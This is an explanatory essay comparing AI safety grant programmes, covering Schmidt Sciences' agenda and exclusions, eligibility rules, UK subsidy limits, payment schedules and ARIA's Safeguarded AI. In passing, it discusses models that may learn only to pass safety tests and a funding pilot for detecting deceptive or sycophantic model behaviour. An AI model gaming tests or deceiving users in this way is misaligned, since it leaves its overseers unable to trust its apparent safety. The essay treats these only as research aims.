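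Like NSF, Schmidt Sciences doubts that a fixed set of tests can show how a model will behave in other situations. A model that passes every test may have learned to be safe, or only to pass those tests. If models often learn only to pass, another test with the same weakness is of little use, and funding should go to finding out what they have learned.

An argument like this is more useful to applicants than a list of topics. A researcher who knows why the foundation distrusts current tests can propose a remedy that nobody there has thought of. If the call said only "evaluations", she would have to guess what was wrong with the existing ones. Reviewers can also reject a proposal that matches a listed question word for word but would teach them very little.

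Schmidt Sciences describes the agenda as its priorities for 2026, so it can correct a mistake the next year, though grants it has already made may last longer. NSF had to choose a standard that would still make sense at its second deadline and for years afterwards.

The drawback is that applicants have to trust the reviewers' judgement more than they would in a call with a fixed list of topics, because they can't easily check whether reviewers will agree that an idea advances an aim.

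### Three aims and two tiers

The agenda has three aims:

- Understand and forecast misalignment in frontier AI systems.
- Develop measurements and remedies that still work outside the conditions in which researchers tried them.
- Oversee systems that are more capable than their supervisors, and deal with risks that arise when many AI agents interact.

For the second aim, the foundation wants tests that measure what they are supposed to measure, predict how a system will behave in real use and keep working after developers start training models to pass them. For the third, it mainly wants experiments, whereas the UK AI Security Institute had asked mathematicians for proofs about debate. Schmidt Sciences wrote that most research on methods like debate had been theoretical and that models were now capable enough for researchers to test when these methods fail.

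Applicants could ask for up to $1 million in the first tier and from $1 million to $5 million or more in the second, for projects lasting one to three years. The foundation used the same criteria for both tiers but set a higher bar for the second, which interested it most. It wanted the larger projects to study a few questions in depth and gave priority to those that would be a main focus for their leaders. It also preferred collaborations between several laboratories.

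With $20 million, a funder could support four projects at $5 million each or 40 at $500,000. A large team with $5 million can build software and run experiments that a team with $500,000 couldn't afford, but funding only four projects gives the funder far fewer chances to pick one that succeeds.

The foundation limits this risk by paying one year at a time. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Science of Trustworthy AI Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), it usually makes a series of one-year gifts, each under a simple letter, and decides on the next one after seeing the team's progress report. A team that wins $3 million over three years can therefore count on only the first year's money, which makes it harder to offer a young researcher a three-year job. The foundation can pay several years in advance where a law or university rule requires it.

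Applicants could request money for computing or time on the foundation's own machines. The foundation also offered credits for using companies' models and help from professional software engineers.

### What one question asks for

Schmidt Sciences asks, under the heading of tail risk, whether researchers can estimate the probability of rare but serious failures, including some that may never appear in a finite set of tests.

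Ordinary testing is bad at ruling out such failures. By the arithmetic used for the delivery robot in the NSF example, a company would need about 30 million tests without a failure to show that a model fails on fewer than one in 10 million requests. If it stopped after 10,000 tests without a failure and users sent 10 million requests a day, the model could still fail seriously 3,000 times a day.

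The problem is worse for agents, because each test may be a long task. Schmidt Sciences' *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI* lists a project titled "Five Nines of Reliability for AI Agents". Five nines means 99.999% reliability, or one failure in 100,000 tasks. Demonstrating that directly would take about 300,000 successful tasks.

Answering the question would therefore require a way to estimate how often a rare event happens from a small number of tests. For example, a team could record how close the model came to a dangerous answer on each of 10,000 requests and use the near misses to predict the number of actual failures in a much larger set. Suppose the team predicts five failures in a million new requests and then runs them. The method passes this first test if the team finds four or seven failures, but not if it finds 60.

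The team would also have to try the method on other models and unfamiliar kinds of request, since Schmidt Sciences wants results that generalise. The team should also say in advance what a failed prediction would mean, perhaps that the most serious failures come without near misses. Schmidt Sciences lists failing to do this among the common reasons proposals are not competitive.

The foundation excludes filters and other model safeguards. If a second team proposed to tackle the same danger with software that screens every answer and blocks the harmful ones, the proposal would be out of scope, even though the software could well prevent more harm within a year than the first team's research. The Challenge Fund, by contrast, named safeguards as a priority. A plan to collect new jailbreaks would also be out of scope for the foundation, unless the team connected it to the basic science of robustness.

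A third team might study whether a fault that developers have fixed comes back when they next retrain the model. None of the 38 headings covers exactly this, but it concerns whether remedies last, so the team could apply under the second aim.

The foundation also excluded research on watermarks and AI policy, as well as tests of dangerous capabilities that require a security clearance or hazardous materials. The AI Safety Fund had asked for research on watermarks and paid for many tests of dangerous capabilities. A researcher turned away by one funder might therefore have won funding from the other if both had been accepting applications at the same time.

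### Broader and narrower calls from the same funder

Schmidt Sciences has changed the breadth of its safety calls several times. *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced its first 27 projects, which received about $370,000 each on average and covered methods for testing and evaluating large language models in general.

Schmidt Sciences' next call, *Safety in the Inference-Time Compute Paradigm* (2025), covered only inference-time compute, the extra computing power that newly released "reasoning models" used to work through a problem before answering. The foundation asked applicants to name the most critical safety challenge or opportunity that the technology had created, and to say in no more than 500 words how they would address it. It offered up to $500,000 for 12 to 18 months of work.

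This is an unusual way to narrow a call, because applicants still chose the problem. It makes sense when a funder sees that a technology matters but has had only a few months to learn how it goes wrong.

At least two of the foundation's grants closely fit that call, although the recipients' notices don't identify the call that funded them. UT Austin's *Wang Receives Science of Trustworthy AI Grant* describes a project to remove sensitive knowledge from a model's written reasoning as well as its final answers. According to Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026), Aylin Caliskan received $300,000 to study whether language models show motivated reasoning, the human habit of arguing towards a conclusion one already favours.

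The 2026 interpretability pilot is much closer to the targeted end. Schmidt Sciences offered $300,000 to $1 million for methods that use a model's internal workings to detect deceptive behaviour and steer the model away from it. The foundation defined deception broadly, to include leaving out relevant facts and agreeing with users at the expense of the truth. But it wanted tools that outperform methods with no access to the model's weights.

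A tool that reads a model's internals might catch 80% of deceptive answers, while a second AI model catches 85% just by reading the conversation, with the same number of false alarms. The tool would then fail the comparison the foundation cares about, even if it were a scientific achievement. The foundation has thus chosen the problem, the family of methods and much of the test. It still welcomed some negative results that a buyer who only wanted a working product would have no reason to pay for, such as evidence that ordinary training consistently beats steering based on interpretability.

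Schmidt Sciences' *AI Interpretability* describes the foundation's earlier plan for an even stricter test, a competition in which "blue teams" would have to find deceptive behaviours they didn't know about in advance. The pilot call doesn't mention the competition.

A few projects could have been ineligible for both 2026 calls. The main call excluded projects solely about interpretability and directed them to the pilot. But the pilot excluded work on forecasting how models generalise, unless the researchers also studied its effect on deception. A team that wanted to make such forecasts using only interpretability would have had to add other methods for the main call or a study of deception for the pilot.

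In June 2026, the foundation joined Google DeepMind and others in the fund for multi-agent safety, as Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026) announced. The main call's third aim already covered the subject, but the joint call went into far more detail. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* lists ten exclusions. One rules out simple games, such as those where two players repeatedly choose to cooperate or cheat, unless the team has a credible way to extend its results to realistic AI agents.

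The table lists the joint call's award limits, taken from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA*. A dash means the announcement has no figure.

| Safety call | What the funder fixed | Size of award | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round (awards announced February 2025) | Testing and evaluation of language models | $10 million over 27 projects | — |
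| Inference-time compute (March 2025) | One technology | Up to $500,000 | 12 to 18 months |
| Science of Trustworthy AI (February 2026) | Three scientific aims | Up to $5 million or more | 1 to 3 years |
| Interpretability pilot (deadline May 2026) | One problem, a family of methods and a comparison | $300,000 to $1 million | 1 to 3 years |
| Multi-agent safety (June 2026, joint) | Risks among agents run by different people or organisations | Up to $1 million | — |

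A funder that issues both broad and narrow calls can match the scope of each to how much it knows about the subject. It can also start small. Schmidt Sciences said that good results from its pilot might lead to a much larger investment in interpretability.

### No public list of winners yet

The foundation planned to decide on both the pilot and the main call in summer 2026. It does not seem to have announced awards from either, although Schmidt Sciences publicised other AI funding in October, including 28 fellowships and $10 million for research on AI and the humanities.

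The winners may already know they were chosen. Caliskan's laboratory announced her award from the 2025 programme only in April 2026. Until the foundation publishes a list of awards, outsiders can't check whether it funded any proposal on an unlisted question or how it divided the money between the two tiers.

### Who checks the agenda?

A few staff and advisers at the foundation can influence what a whole field studies, and no voter or legislature can remove them. In *Oh Laude-y!*, Bak-Coleman (2026) made a related complaint about the Laude Institute, which a venture capitalist launched. A committee there will choose eight teams for grants of $250,000, and the teams will then compete for $10 million. Bak-Coleman objected that the topics favour research that industry prefers, and that NSF is contributing $17.25 million of public money.

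Schmidt Sciences funds its own calls with its founders' money, so taxpayers have less reason to complain, but some of its choices raise similar questions about industry influence. Eric Schmidt has invested in Anthropic and used to run Google. The foundation says three papers inspired the multi-agent call, and all three came from its partners in the call, one of which is Google DeepMind. These partners may know the subject best, but researchers with no connection to the funders might have started from different problems.

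As with the AI Safety Fund, the exclusion of "policy and AI governance" also makes it hard to use the money to study how AI companies behave. It is unclear how strictly the foundation applies this rule. When applicants asked for examples of excluded policy work, Schmidt Sciences mentioned only research meant to advocate a particular policy or law, which is much narrower than the written exclusion.

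The foundation publishes the agenda, so anyone can see what it leaves out, criticise it or fund the missing work. Experts from universities, companies and non-profits informed the questions, and outside reviewers help judge the proposals. But the agenda doesn't name the experts, so readers can't tell whether they disagreed with one another or with the staff.

The first group of grantees is better evidence that the foundation is open to differing views on AI. It included Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and Arvind Narayanan, who co-wrote *AI Snake Oil*, a book that criticises exaggerated claims about AI.

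A mistaken agenda also does less damage if other funders make different mistakes. But Schmidt Sciences also supports the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project, so having several funders gives less protection than it appears to. When it joined the Alignment Project, Schmidt Sciences named four members of the project's advisory board. It had already funded the research of two of them, Bengio and Zico Kolter.

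## Who can apply, and whether that matters more than the topic

A proposal on a topic the funder wants can still be rejected because of who submitted it. For example, Schmidt Sciences did not allow companies to lead projects in its 2026 call.

Eligibility rules can look purely administrative. A funder needs a legal body that can sign an agreement and account for the money, and a good researcher without one can often find a university or charity to do this. The opposing view is that these rules determine much of what researchers study. Small non-profits, companies and people without an employer do a lot of AI safety work, and if they study different problems from professors, a funder that excludes them also misses research on those problems.

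### The rules of the six calls

NSF accepted proposals only from American organisations. Colleges and universities, including community colleges, could apply if they had US accreditation and a US campus. Non-profits such as museums, observatories, research laboratories and professional societies could also apply if they were directly connected to education or research. An organisation could submit any number of proposals, but each investigator could join only one proposal per deadline, even as a consultant, and could hold a senior role in no more than two awards.

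For the Systemic Safety Grants, the AI Safety Institute required a project lead based in the UK. The lead could work for an organisation that the national research funder, UK Research and Innovation, already supported, such as a university, or for a business or other non-academic body that could legally receive UK subsidies and offered a research environment "of international standing". Researchers abroad could be co-leads, and up to 30% of the total cost (£60,000 of a £200,000 grant) could go to them and other international partners. If the UK-based lead left, a co-lead based abroad could not take over. Each person could lead one application and co-lead one other.

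The AI Security Institute dropped the nationality rule for the Challenge Fund. On its grants page, it invited applications from researchers at academic institutions and non-profits in any country, but not from companies.

The Alignment Project accepted applications from academic institutions, non-profits and companies. UK AISI defined an academic institution as one that can receive money from its own country's research funding agency, and a non-profit as a body registered as such where it is based. Companies had to meet extra terms set by whichever funder backed them. UK AISI had changed its eligibility rules twice in nine months. It first accepted British companies but no foreign lead applicants, then foreign lead applicants but no companies, and finally accepted both in the Alignment Project.

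The AI Safety Fund's 2024 requests had the widest range of eligible applicants, including independent researchers and "mission-driven" companies. The fund did not define "mission-driven" in its biosecurity request. It said it planned to make biosecurity and cybersecurity grants of $350,000 to $600,000, which is a lot for one person to spend in a year.

Schmidt Sciences required the recipient to hold 501(c)(3) status, the US tax category for charities, or a foreign equivalent. A new non-profit could apply before it had this status but needed it by the final stage of selection. Companies could join a project as partners.

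### Five applicants, six calls

Suppose five applicants have equally good proposals, and each proposal is in scope for all six calls:

- a professor at an American university
- a registered research non-profit in Canada
- a British start-up that sells software for monitoring AI agents
- a researcher who lives in Britain and has no employer
- a doctoral student at a British university, who is not its employee.

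| Call | US professor | Canadian non-profit | UK start-up | Unaffiliated researcher | UK doctoral student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Systemic Safety Grants | As co-lead | As co-lead | If it meets two conditions | No | No |
| Challenge Fund | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unclear |
| Alignment Project | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a limit on grants | With a host | As collaborator |
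| AI Safety Fund (2024 requests) | Yes | Yes | If "mission-driven" | Probably with a host | If the university signs |
| Schmidt Sciences | Yes | After a legal check | As partner | If a charity takes the award | If the university takes the award |

The professor can lead a project in five of the six calls. For the Systemic Safety Grants, she would have to find a British lead, and she and any other foreign partners could together receive at most 30% of the money. Eligibility is a minor problem for her and matters much less than the scope of each call.

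The Canadian non-profit is ineligible at NSF only because it is based in Canada. One of its staff could co-lead a Systemic Safety project if the non-profit counts as a research organisation. It can apply directly to the other four calls. Before Schmidt Sciences can pay it, an outside service has to confirm that it is equivalent to an American public charity, which can take up to 90 days. Schmidt Sciences covers the cost of this check. It also advises foreign recipients to find other money for trips to the US, because American tax rules can apply to funds they spend there.

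The start-up was ineligible for NSF funding because of its country and because NSF did not accept companies as applicants. For the Systemic Safety Grants, it has to be eligible for subsidies and show that it offers a research environment of international standing. The second condition sounds hard for a start-up with five employees, but the health technology company Newton's Tree met it. The start-up can't apply to the Challenge Fund under the published rules. With Schmidt Sciences, it would need a university or non-profit to lead, and would lose control of the budget.

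Whether a student can lead a project depends mostly on employment. For the Alignment Project, the AI Security Institute required the lead applicant to have an employment contract with the host organisation throughout the grant. If a student led a shortlisted proposal, the institute would ask the team to put an employed member in charge. The student could still do the work and receive a salary from the grant. This rule probably excludes few ideas, because a supervisor can take the formal lead, but it gives the supervisor a veto.

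The Systemic Safety Grants had the same employment condition. The Challenge Fund was for researchers "based at" a university, which could include students, though the institute may have meant staff. The AI Safety Fund's request on AI agents had no employment rule but required applicants to confirm that they could sign its grant agreement. A student would normally have to persuade the university to sign. Schmidt Sciences doesn't explicitly bar students from leading a project, but the university would have to receive the award.

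A researcher without an employer has the fewest options. NSF funded only organisations, so at most she could join an American team as a paid consultant. The Systemic Safety Grants required leads and co-leads to have an employer, although a university could have hired her as a subcontractor. Schmidt Sciences invited "individual researchers" in its call, but clarified in its answers to applicants that it meant individuals at universities or research institutions. She could found a non-profit or find an existing one to receive the money.

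The AI Safety Fund said it planned to support independent researchers, among others, but fundsforNGOs described them as "affiliated with" universities, research institutions, charities or social enterprises. If the fund required such an affiliation, researchers without one would not have qualified as independent researchers.

### How the Alignment Project finds a host

The Alignment Project made an unusual offer to unaffiliated researchers, but they could easily have missed it. Before reaching the main application form, applicants had to name an organisation of an eligible type and confirm that they had authority to begin an application on its behalf. Anyone who read only the guidance would probably have concluded that people without an organisation could not apply.

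The AI Security Institute gave a different answer at its webinar and published it on 13 August 2025, two weeks after the call opened. It said that independent researchers were welcome and that it would usually pair them with an organisation to receive and manage the grant. Elsewhere in the same document, it said only that it "may" match researchers with hosts, case by case.

Under this arrangement, the researcher submits her idea first. If the institute wants to fund it, a university or charity signs the agreement, receives the monthly payments and passes the money on to her. For the Systemic Safety Grants, she would have needed an employer first, and would have had to show it the application in time for its own checks. Few organisations will hire someone for a project with a 7% chance of funding, but a host is much easier to find once the funder has shown interest.

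The host still takes a risk, because it is responsible for the work of someone it did not choose. It may reasonably want a fee or some say over the project. It is unclear whether the host must employ her, since the institute described matching as an administrative arrangement but elsewhere defined affiliation as an employment contract.

Matching doesn't make up for a lack of experience either. When someone asked about career changers, the institute replied that approval was less likely without evidence that the applicant had successfully delivered work in the field.

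### The £315,000 limit on small subsidies

The British start-up has a different problem, which comes from subsidy law. A subsidy is public support that gives a business an advantage it could not have got on commercial terms. The UK controls subsidies so that public bodies don't unnecessarily harm competition, for example by paying one company's costs while its rivals pay their own.

The UK's subsidy control rules apply to an "enterprise". Section 7 of the Subsidy Control Act 2022, *Enterprise*, defines this as a person or group that offers goods or services on a market, to the extent that it does so. A charity can therefore be an enterprise for part of its work. The UK government's guide for recipients, *Subsidy Control*, gives the example of a charity that charges for training courses. A non-profit that sells safety tests to AI companies could also be an enterprise for that work, even if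 its basic research is outside the rules.

A public body can avoid most of the legal requirements by giving a small subsidy known as minimal financial assistance. Section 36 of the Act, *Minimal financial assistance*, limits an enterprise to £315,000 in total over the current financial year to date and the previous two, with each year ending on 31 March. Some support for public services, such as rural bus routes, counts towards the same total.

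Suppose the start-up received £200,000 of this assistance in January 2024 and the institute wants to give it a grant in November 2025. All assistance since 1 April 2023 counts towards the limit, so the start-up can receive only £115,000 more. If the institute waits until 1 April 2026, only assistance since 1 April 2024 counts, so the start-up can receive the full £315,000.

The limit covers all companies under common control. If the start-up's parent company had received another £60,000 in the same period, £55,000 would be left in November, just above the Alignment Project's £50,000 minimum. Free computing time from a public body would also count towards the limit, at its cash value.

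An applicant could easily misread the Alignment Project's version of this rule. The AI Security Institute wrote that an enterprise "must not have received more than" £315,000 in the past three fiscal years. The start-up meets that condition, but the law also counts the new grant toward the limit, so the start-up could be eligible to apply for £1 million but unable to accept more than £115,000 as minimal financial assistance.

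The law does let public bodies give companies larger subsidies. According to *Subsidy Control*, they must first consider seven principles, including whether the subsidy is as small as possible for its purpose and will change what the recipient does. Only very large subsidies, generally £25 million or more, need an outside review. The institute could in principle have used this procedure to give a company £450,000, the average Alignment Project award. It seems to have preferred the simpler route, which limits companies to small grants.

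### Investment as a way round the limit

Companies can also get money from the Alignment Project's private investors. If an investor uses its own money to buy shares at a commercial price, the investment normally isn't a subsidy, so it doesn't count towards the £315,000 limit.

Suppose the start-up needs £500,000 and an investor values it at £2 million before the investment. The investor pays £500,000 for 20% of the company, which is then worth £2.5 million. The start-up gets more than four times what it could accept as a grant in November.

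The investor has to make its own decision, because private money can in some cases count as public money under the *Subsidy Control Act 2022*. One relevant factor is how much control a public authority has over the person providing it. If an investor chooses companies for its own commercial reasons, its money should still count as private, even if it first heard of those companies through a government call.

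The main drawback of equity is that investors want a return. They may well back the start-up's monitoring software, because other companies would pay for it. They have little reason to back research that would mainly benefit the public, such as a free public test or a proof that a training method can fail, even if a company has the best people to produce it. The institute also warned that projects with venture capital might face extra limits on publishing commercial or sensitive information.

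### What strict rules protect and what they exclude

Preventing fraud is the simplest reason for strict eligibility rules. The Alignment Project team checks an applicant's legal registration and finances and can reject one that looks unstable. A registered organisation usually has accounts to inspect and assets from which a funder can recover misspent money, while an individual may have neither. But a young non-profit with two months of savings might fail a financial check even if its research is excellent. Paying in arrears also reduces the risk of fraud, but small organisations may not have the cash to wait. This is partly why the AI Security Institute moved the Challenge Fund to monthly payments.

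NSF can reasonably defend its restriction to American organisations on the grounds that taxpayers may expect public research money to support researchers at home. But public funders can choose other rules, as the UK government did when it opened two of its three calls to lead applicants from any country. Governments can also fund companies directly. Innovate UK's *Frontier AI Discovery* is open to British businesses of any size, but they must carry out the project in the UK and intend to exploit the results in or from the UK.

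Host institutions also help researchers complete their projects. A university can provide ethics review, secure data storage and payroll administration, and it can often replace a researcher who falls ill. This support matters a lot for experiments on dangerous viruses and much less for testing public chatbots on a laptop. Reviewers already judge whether a team can do the work, so a rule about applicants' legal status partly repeats that judgement using worse information.

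Private funders also differ on whether applicants need a host organisation. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) won't recommend money for an individual without a fiscal sponsor, an organisation that receives a grant on someone else's behalf. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is willing to give early funding to people who have not yet set up an organisation. Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* on security technologies for AI is open to individuals, and to companies that can explain why they need a grant. Public and private funders can therefore both choose whether to require a host, based on risk and paperwork.

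Whether eligibility matters more than the topic depends on the applicant. The topic matters more for the professor, and for the Canadian non-profit in calls outside the US. Eligibility matters more for the start-up, which could not lead a project on any topic in three of the six calls. The employment rules probably change the research less than the rules on companies do, because a student can ask a supervisor to sign the application, while a company can't easily become a charity.

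Eligibility could matter more in future, because the AI Security Institute describes the grants it expects to run next as "academic". If the institute means that literally, companies and unaffiliated researchers may not get another government-led call as open to them as the Alignment Project.

### The data that would settle it

Funders have most of the evidence about what their rules exclude. They could publish how many applications they rejected as ineligible, broken down by type of applicant and subject, next to the same figures for eligible applications.

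Suppose a funder receives 800 applications and rejects 60 as ineligible. If 10% of the eligible applications and 10% of the ineligible ones are about monitoring AI agents, the eligibility rules affect who does the research but probably not what it is about. If 40 of the 60 ineligible applications are about monitoring, but only 10 of the 740 eligible ones are, the rules have removed most of the proposals on that subject.

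The funder could also ask reviewers to score a sample of the ineligible proposals without knowing who wrote them. If nearly all were weak, the rules would have excluded little good research. A year later, the funder could check how many of the rejected applicants had found a host or another funder, and whether they had changed their subject to do so.

These figures would still leave out people who read the rules and never applied. The Alignment Project's online form required applicants to confirm their eligibility before they could describe their research. A funder could instead ask everyone for their type of organisation and a one-sentence summary of their research before checking their eligibility.

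## Whether the rules on public money prevent precise targeting

NSF and the UK AI Security Institute gave applicants more choice of problem than the AI Safety Fund or Schmidt Sciences' interpretability pilot did, possibly because they had to. Public funders must treat every applicant equally, judge proposals by criteria published in advance, and account for their spending every year. If a public funder asks for one exact experiment, the losing teams may suspect that it wrote the call for the winner. If the experiment stops being useful before the deadline, officials can't privately agree on a better one with the strongest team. A broad call avoids both problems because applicants choose what to propose.

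The opposing view is that these rules control how an agency runs a competition and pays the winners, so the agency can name as precise a problem as it likes, provided it announces the problem publicly. A precise request may also be easier to judge fairly, since reviewers can compare four plans for the same experiment more reliably than they can compare a proof about debate with a study of hospital staff.

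### What equal treatment rules out

UK AISI did not reply individually when applicants to the Alignment Project emailed questions about their own projects. If a question was relevant to other applicants, the institute removed the details of the project and published a general answer. A team that asked whether it could test a monitor for AI agents on a company's private logs would get a vaguer answer than it wanted, and its competitors could read it too. Some teams with unusual ideas probably preferred not to ask. Shortlisted teams could speak privately to their research sponsor, so the rule mattered mostly in the first stage.

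The institute also required every successful proposal to pass the same five criteria, so it could not exempt a promising team from any of them. But it could change its priorities for all applicants, as it did halfway through the Challenge Fund, and it could still ask for a proof of a single named conjecture.

Equal treatment is a more serious obstacle when only one team can do the work. If the institute wanted an experiment on data that only one university holds, an open competition would be a formality. For its first round, the AI Safety Fund could invite the researchers it wanted. A public funder would have to justify doing the same, or describe the problem more loosely so that others could compete.

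Public funders also tend to offer everyone the same contract. The AI Security Institute told applicants that its funding agreement was "typically not negotiable". The UK government publishes a template for such contracts, the *Model Grant Funding Agreement (MGFA)* (2025). Standard terms save legal work and stop large universities from using their lawyers to get a better deal, but they can fit some projects badly. For example, the Alignment Project ends its agreement with a university if the researcher moves to another one. This rule is unlikely to matter in a six-month project but could easily disrupt a two-year one.

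### NSF's formats and six-month target

NSF is particularly strict about the form of a proposal. Besides the four required headings and the 15-page limit, its safety call allowed each person to join only one proposal per deadline, and NSF warned that "no exceptions will be made". If a consultant joined two, NSF would accept the one that arrived first and return the other without review, so a team could lose its chance of $1.5 million because of someone with a minor role.

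These rules make it easier to treat hundreds of proposals alike, but they work equally well for a narrow call. The timetable is a better argument for a broad call. NSF tries to tell applicants within six months of the deadline whether it has recommended their proposals. The first deadline was about three months after NSF published the call, so applicants could expect a decision within about nine months of publication. A separate office then checks the budget, and only its officers can commit the money. Researchers who hire staff before then do so at their own risk. At least two second-round projects began in October 2024, more than eight months after the January deadline.

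Such a long wait is a good reason to ask for general methods instead of tests of a particular chatbot. However, public grants don't have to be slow. The AI Security Institute planned to decide on full proposals within five weeks, while the privately financed AI Safety Fund took nine or ten months.

### Does the financial year explain the short projects?

The AI Security Institute recommended that projects it funded directly last four to six months, compared with six to 24 months for the Alignment Project as a whole. The institute might have wanted its own projects to finish before the British government's financial year ended on 31 March.

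The dates don't fit this explanation very well. The institute planned to announce its decisions between 5 and 19 November 2025. Winners had two weeks to sign the agreement and should ideally have started within another two. A team that heard on 19 November and used all four weeks would have started on 17 December, with about three and a half months of the financial year left. Even a team that started on 5 November would have had less than five months. No six-month project could have finished before the financial year ended, though a four-month project could have if it started promptly.

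The institute also allowed projects to start in March 2026 if they needed to align with the next financial year. Its Systemic Safety Grants, which were due to start in February 2025 and last up to 12 months, fell mostly in the following financial year. The standard agreement from DSIT, the government department that includes the institute, lets the department raise or lower a grant for the next financial year. In the US, NSF planned to use $10 million from each of two annual budgets for projects that could last up to four years.

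Annual accounts can still affect a grant in smaller ways. If DSIT pays in advance and the grantee has not spent or committed all the money by 31 March, the department can demand the rest back within 30 days. Officials with money left in the autumn may also prefer projects that can spend it by spring. But the institute gave no reason for recommending short projects, and it may have wanted quick results because the models it tests change often.

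Short projects suit teams that are already staffed. A university that takes three months to hire a researcher would use up half of a six-month grant, although the UK AI Security Institute said applicants could build recruitment time into their plans. The institute's *The Alignment Project Cost Guidance* excludes training costs on the grounds that teams should already have the skills they need.

Six months may be enough to run a well-defined experiment but rarely to develop a new theory. The recommendation therefore probably encouraged precise projects, which is the opposite of what the argument about public money implies.

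### How much a small non-profit has to advance

Suppose a small non-profit wins £200,000 from the AI Security Institute and spends it evenly over six 30-day months, about £33,333 a month. The institute, which pays in arrears, repays each month's costs 30 days after the month ends. The table shows the non-profit's position at the end of each month, just before that day's payment arrives.

| End of month | Spent so far | Repaid so far | Advanced by the non-profit |
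|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £33,333 | £0 | £33,333 |
| 2 | £66,667 | £0 | £66,667 |
| 3 | £100,000 | £33,333 | £66,667 |
| 4 | £133,333 | £66,667 | £66,667 |
| 5 | £166,667 | £100,000 | £66,667 |
| 6 | £200,000 | £133,333 | £66,667 |
| 7 | £200,000 | £166,667 | £33,333 |

The non-profit needs £66,667 of its own money, a third of the grant, and doesn't get all of it back until a month after the project ends.

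Under DSIT's agreement, the wait could well be longer. The grantee must pay its bills before it claims, and must claim by the tenth working day of the next month. The department then pays within 30 days of approving the claim. If the non-profit claims two weeks after the month ends and the department takes a week to approve it, the money could arrive 51 days after the month ends. The non-profit would then need £90,000.

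The grant recipient can't easily borrow the difference, because it needs the department's written consent to take out a loan in connection with the grant. The institute will consider one advance payment only in exceptional circumstances.

Spreading the same £200,000 over 12 months would halve the monthly spending, and the non-profit would need only £33,333 in the simpler example. The recommendation to finish within six months therefore makes the cash problem worse.

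Other public funders use different schedules, and not all of them pay in arrears. Innovate UK pays quarterly in arrears, according to its *Project Setup for Successful Applicants* (2023). If each payment also took 30 days, the non-profit would need £133,333. The UK's research councils, which fund research at universities and elsewhere, usually pay every three months on a set schedule and make the first payment once the host confirms that the project has started, according to UKRI's *Getting your funding*.

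Schmidt Sciences usually makes gifts for a year at a time. If it pays at the start of the year, a non-profit with little cash can begin work immediately.

These differences affect who can accept a grant more than what the funder can ask for. A non-profit with £50,000 in savings might have to decline the institute's money even if it had proposed exactly the experiment the institute wanted.

### Overheads and changes of plan

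The funders also differ on overheads. The Alignment Project covers all eligible costs and lets hosts claim no overheads, claim 20% of labour costs, or calculate a figure for the institute to check. The 20% option is faster because it requires no further documents. UKRI, which includes the research councils, usually pays 80% of a project's full cost. ARIA, the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, pays all verified costs, including overheads, partly to speed up contracting (ARIA, 2024).

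Suppose a project has £150,000 in salaries, £50,000 in other direct costs and £60,000 in overheads, for a full cost of £260,000.

| Funder | Pays | Left for the host |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 20% of labour costs | £230,000 | £30,000 |
| Alignment Project, calculated overheads accepted in full | £260,000 | £0 |
| UKRI, usual rate | £208,000 | £52,000 |
| ARIA | £260,000 | £0 |
| Schmidt Sciences, 10% of direct costs | £220,000 | £40,000 |

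The private foundation is less generous than two of the three public funders in this example. NSF set no special limit on overheads in its safety call and banned hosts from volunteering to pay part of the cost. The ban probably stops rich universities from making their proposals look like better value. ARIA, by contrast, counts a contribution in a proposal's favour if it makes the project more likely to succeed.

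A precise project is especially likely to need a change of plan. For example, a team may have promised to test a safeguard on a model that its developer then withdraws. Under DSIT's agreement, the team can't switch to another model on its own, but both sides can sign a change to the agreement. The department can also change the scope of the work or the size of the grant with reasonable written notice. The department reviews each grant monthly, and either side can end the agreement with 30 working days' notice.

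The terms are one-sided, but they give an ordinary government department plenty of power to redirect research. The institute's standard contract would let it choose a new target every two months.

Private funders are not always more flexible. Schmidt Sciences reviews progress before each year's gift, which probably gives a team more freedom during the year but less certainty about the next year's funding. The AI Safety Fund asked applicants to confirm in advance that they could sign its grant agreement, so its terms may have been just as hard to negotiate as the institute's.

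### A public agency that names its targets

The strongest evidence that public money can pay for precise work is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million ARIA programme that uses mathematical proof to make software and AI systems safer. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI: Cybersecurity* (2026) offered £20 million to three to six "blue teams", which would build secure software, and one "red team", which would attack it. Each blue team would receive about £2.5–3.5 million for 10 to 15 months of work, so the projects would run past the end of a financial year.

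ARIA fixed the general method, which is to use AI to write machine-checked proofs that software has the security properties its designers intended. It also described the kind of software it wanted and gave six detailed examples. One was SSH, which administrators use to control servers remotely. The team would have to prove, among other things, that nobody can open a session without completing a valid login, whatever data they send. Applicants could propose other targets, but ARIA's staff had to approve the final choice.

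The teams work in eight-week cycles. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying its software, and the red team then attacks it for a week. In the last week, the blue team studies the results and agrees with ARIA on its next target. The schedule runs from September 2026 to November 2027, which allows about seven cycles.

ARIA wants to change targets this often because it expects AI to keep reducing the work that proofs take. Researchers took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of code in seL4, the core of an operating system. At that rate, four people would verify about 160 lines in six weeks. If AI makes them a hundred times faster, they could verify 16,000, so a target that seemed ambitious in September could be too easy by spring.

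ARIA accepts several of the constraints that supposedly force public funders to write broad calls. It publishes its criteria, shares answers that are relevant to all applicants and refuses to negotiate its funding terms. It also limits travel costs. Its *Eligible expenditure guidance* normally caps London hotels at £200 a night. But ARIA negotiates the activities, milestones and budget with each winner before signing.

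Most of its control over the research comes from its programme directors, who each design a programme, oversee the selection of projects and work with the teams afterwards. Outside experts advise on the proposals, but the final choice depends on how the projects fit together, so a director can turn down a good proposal that duplicates another.

### How much depends on ARIA's legal freedoms?

Parliament gave ARIA unusual freedom in the Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022. The Act allows the agency to give particular weight to research that could bring large benefits but has a high risk of failure. Parliament also exempted ARIA from the main public procurement rules and left it outside the Freedom of Information Act, which gives people a right to request records from most public bodies.

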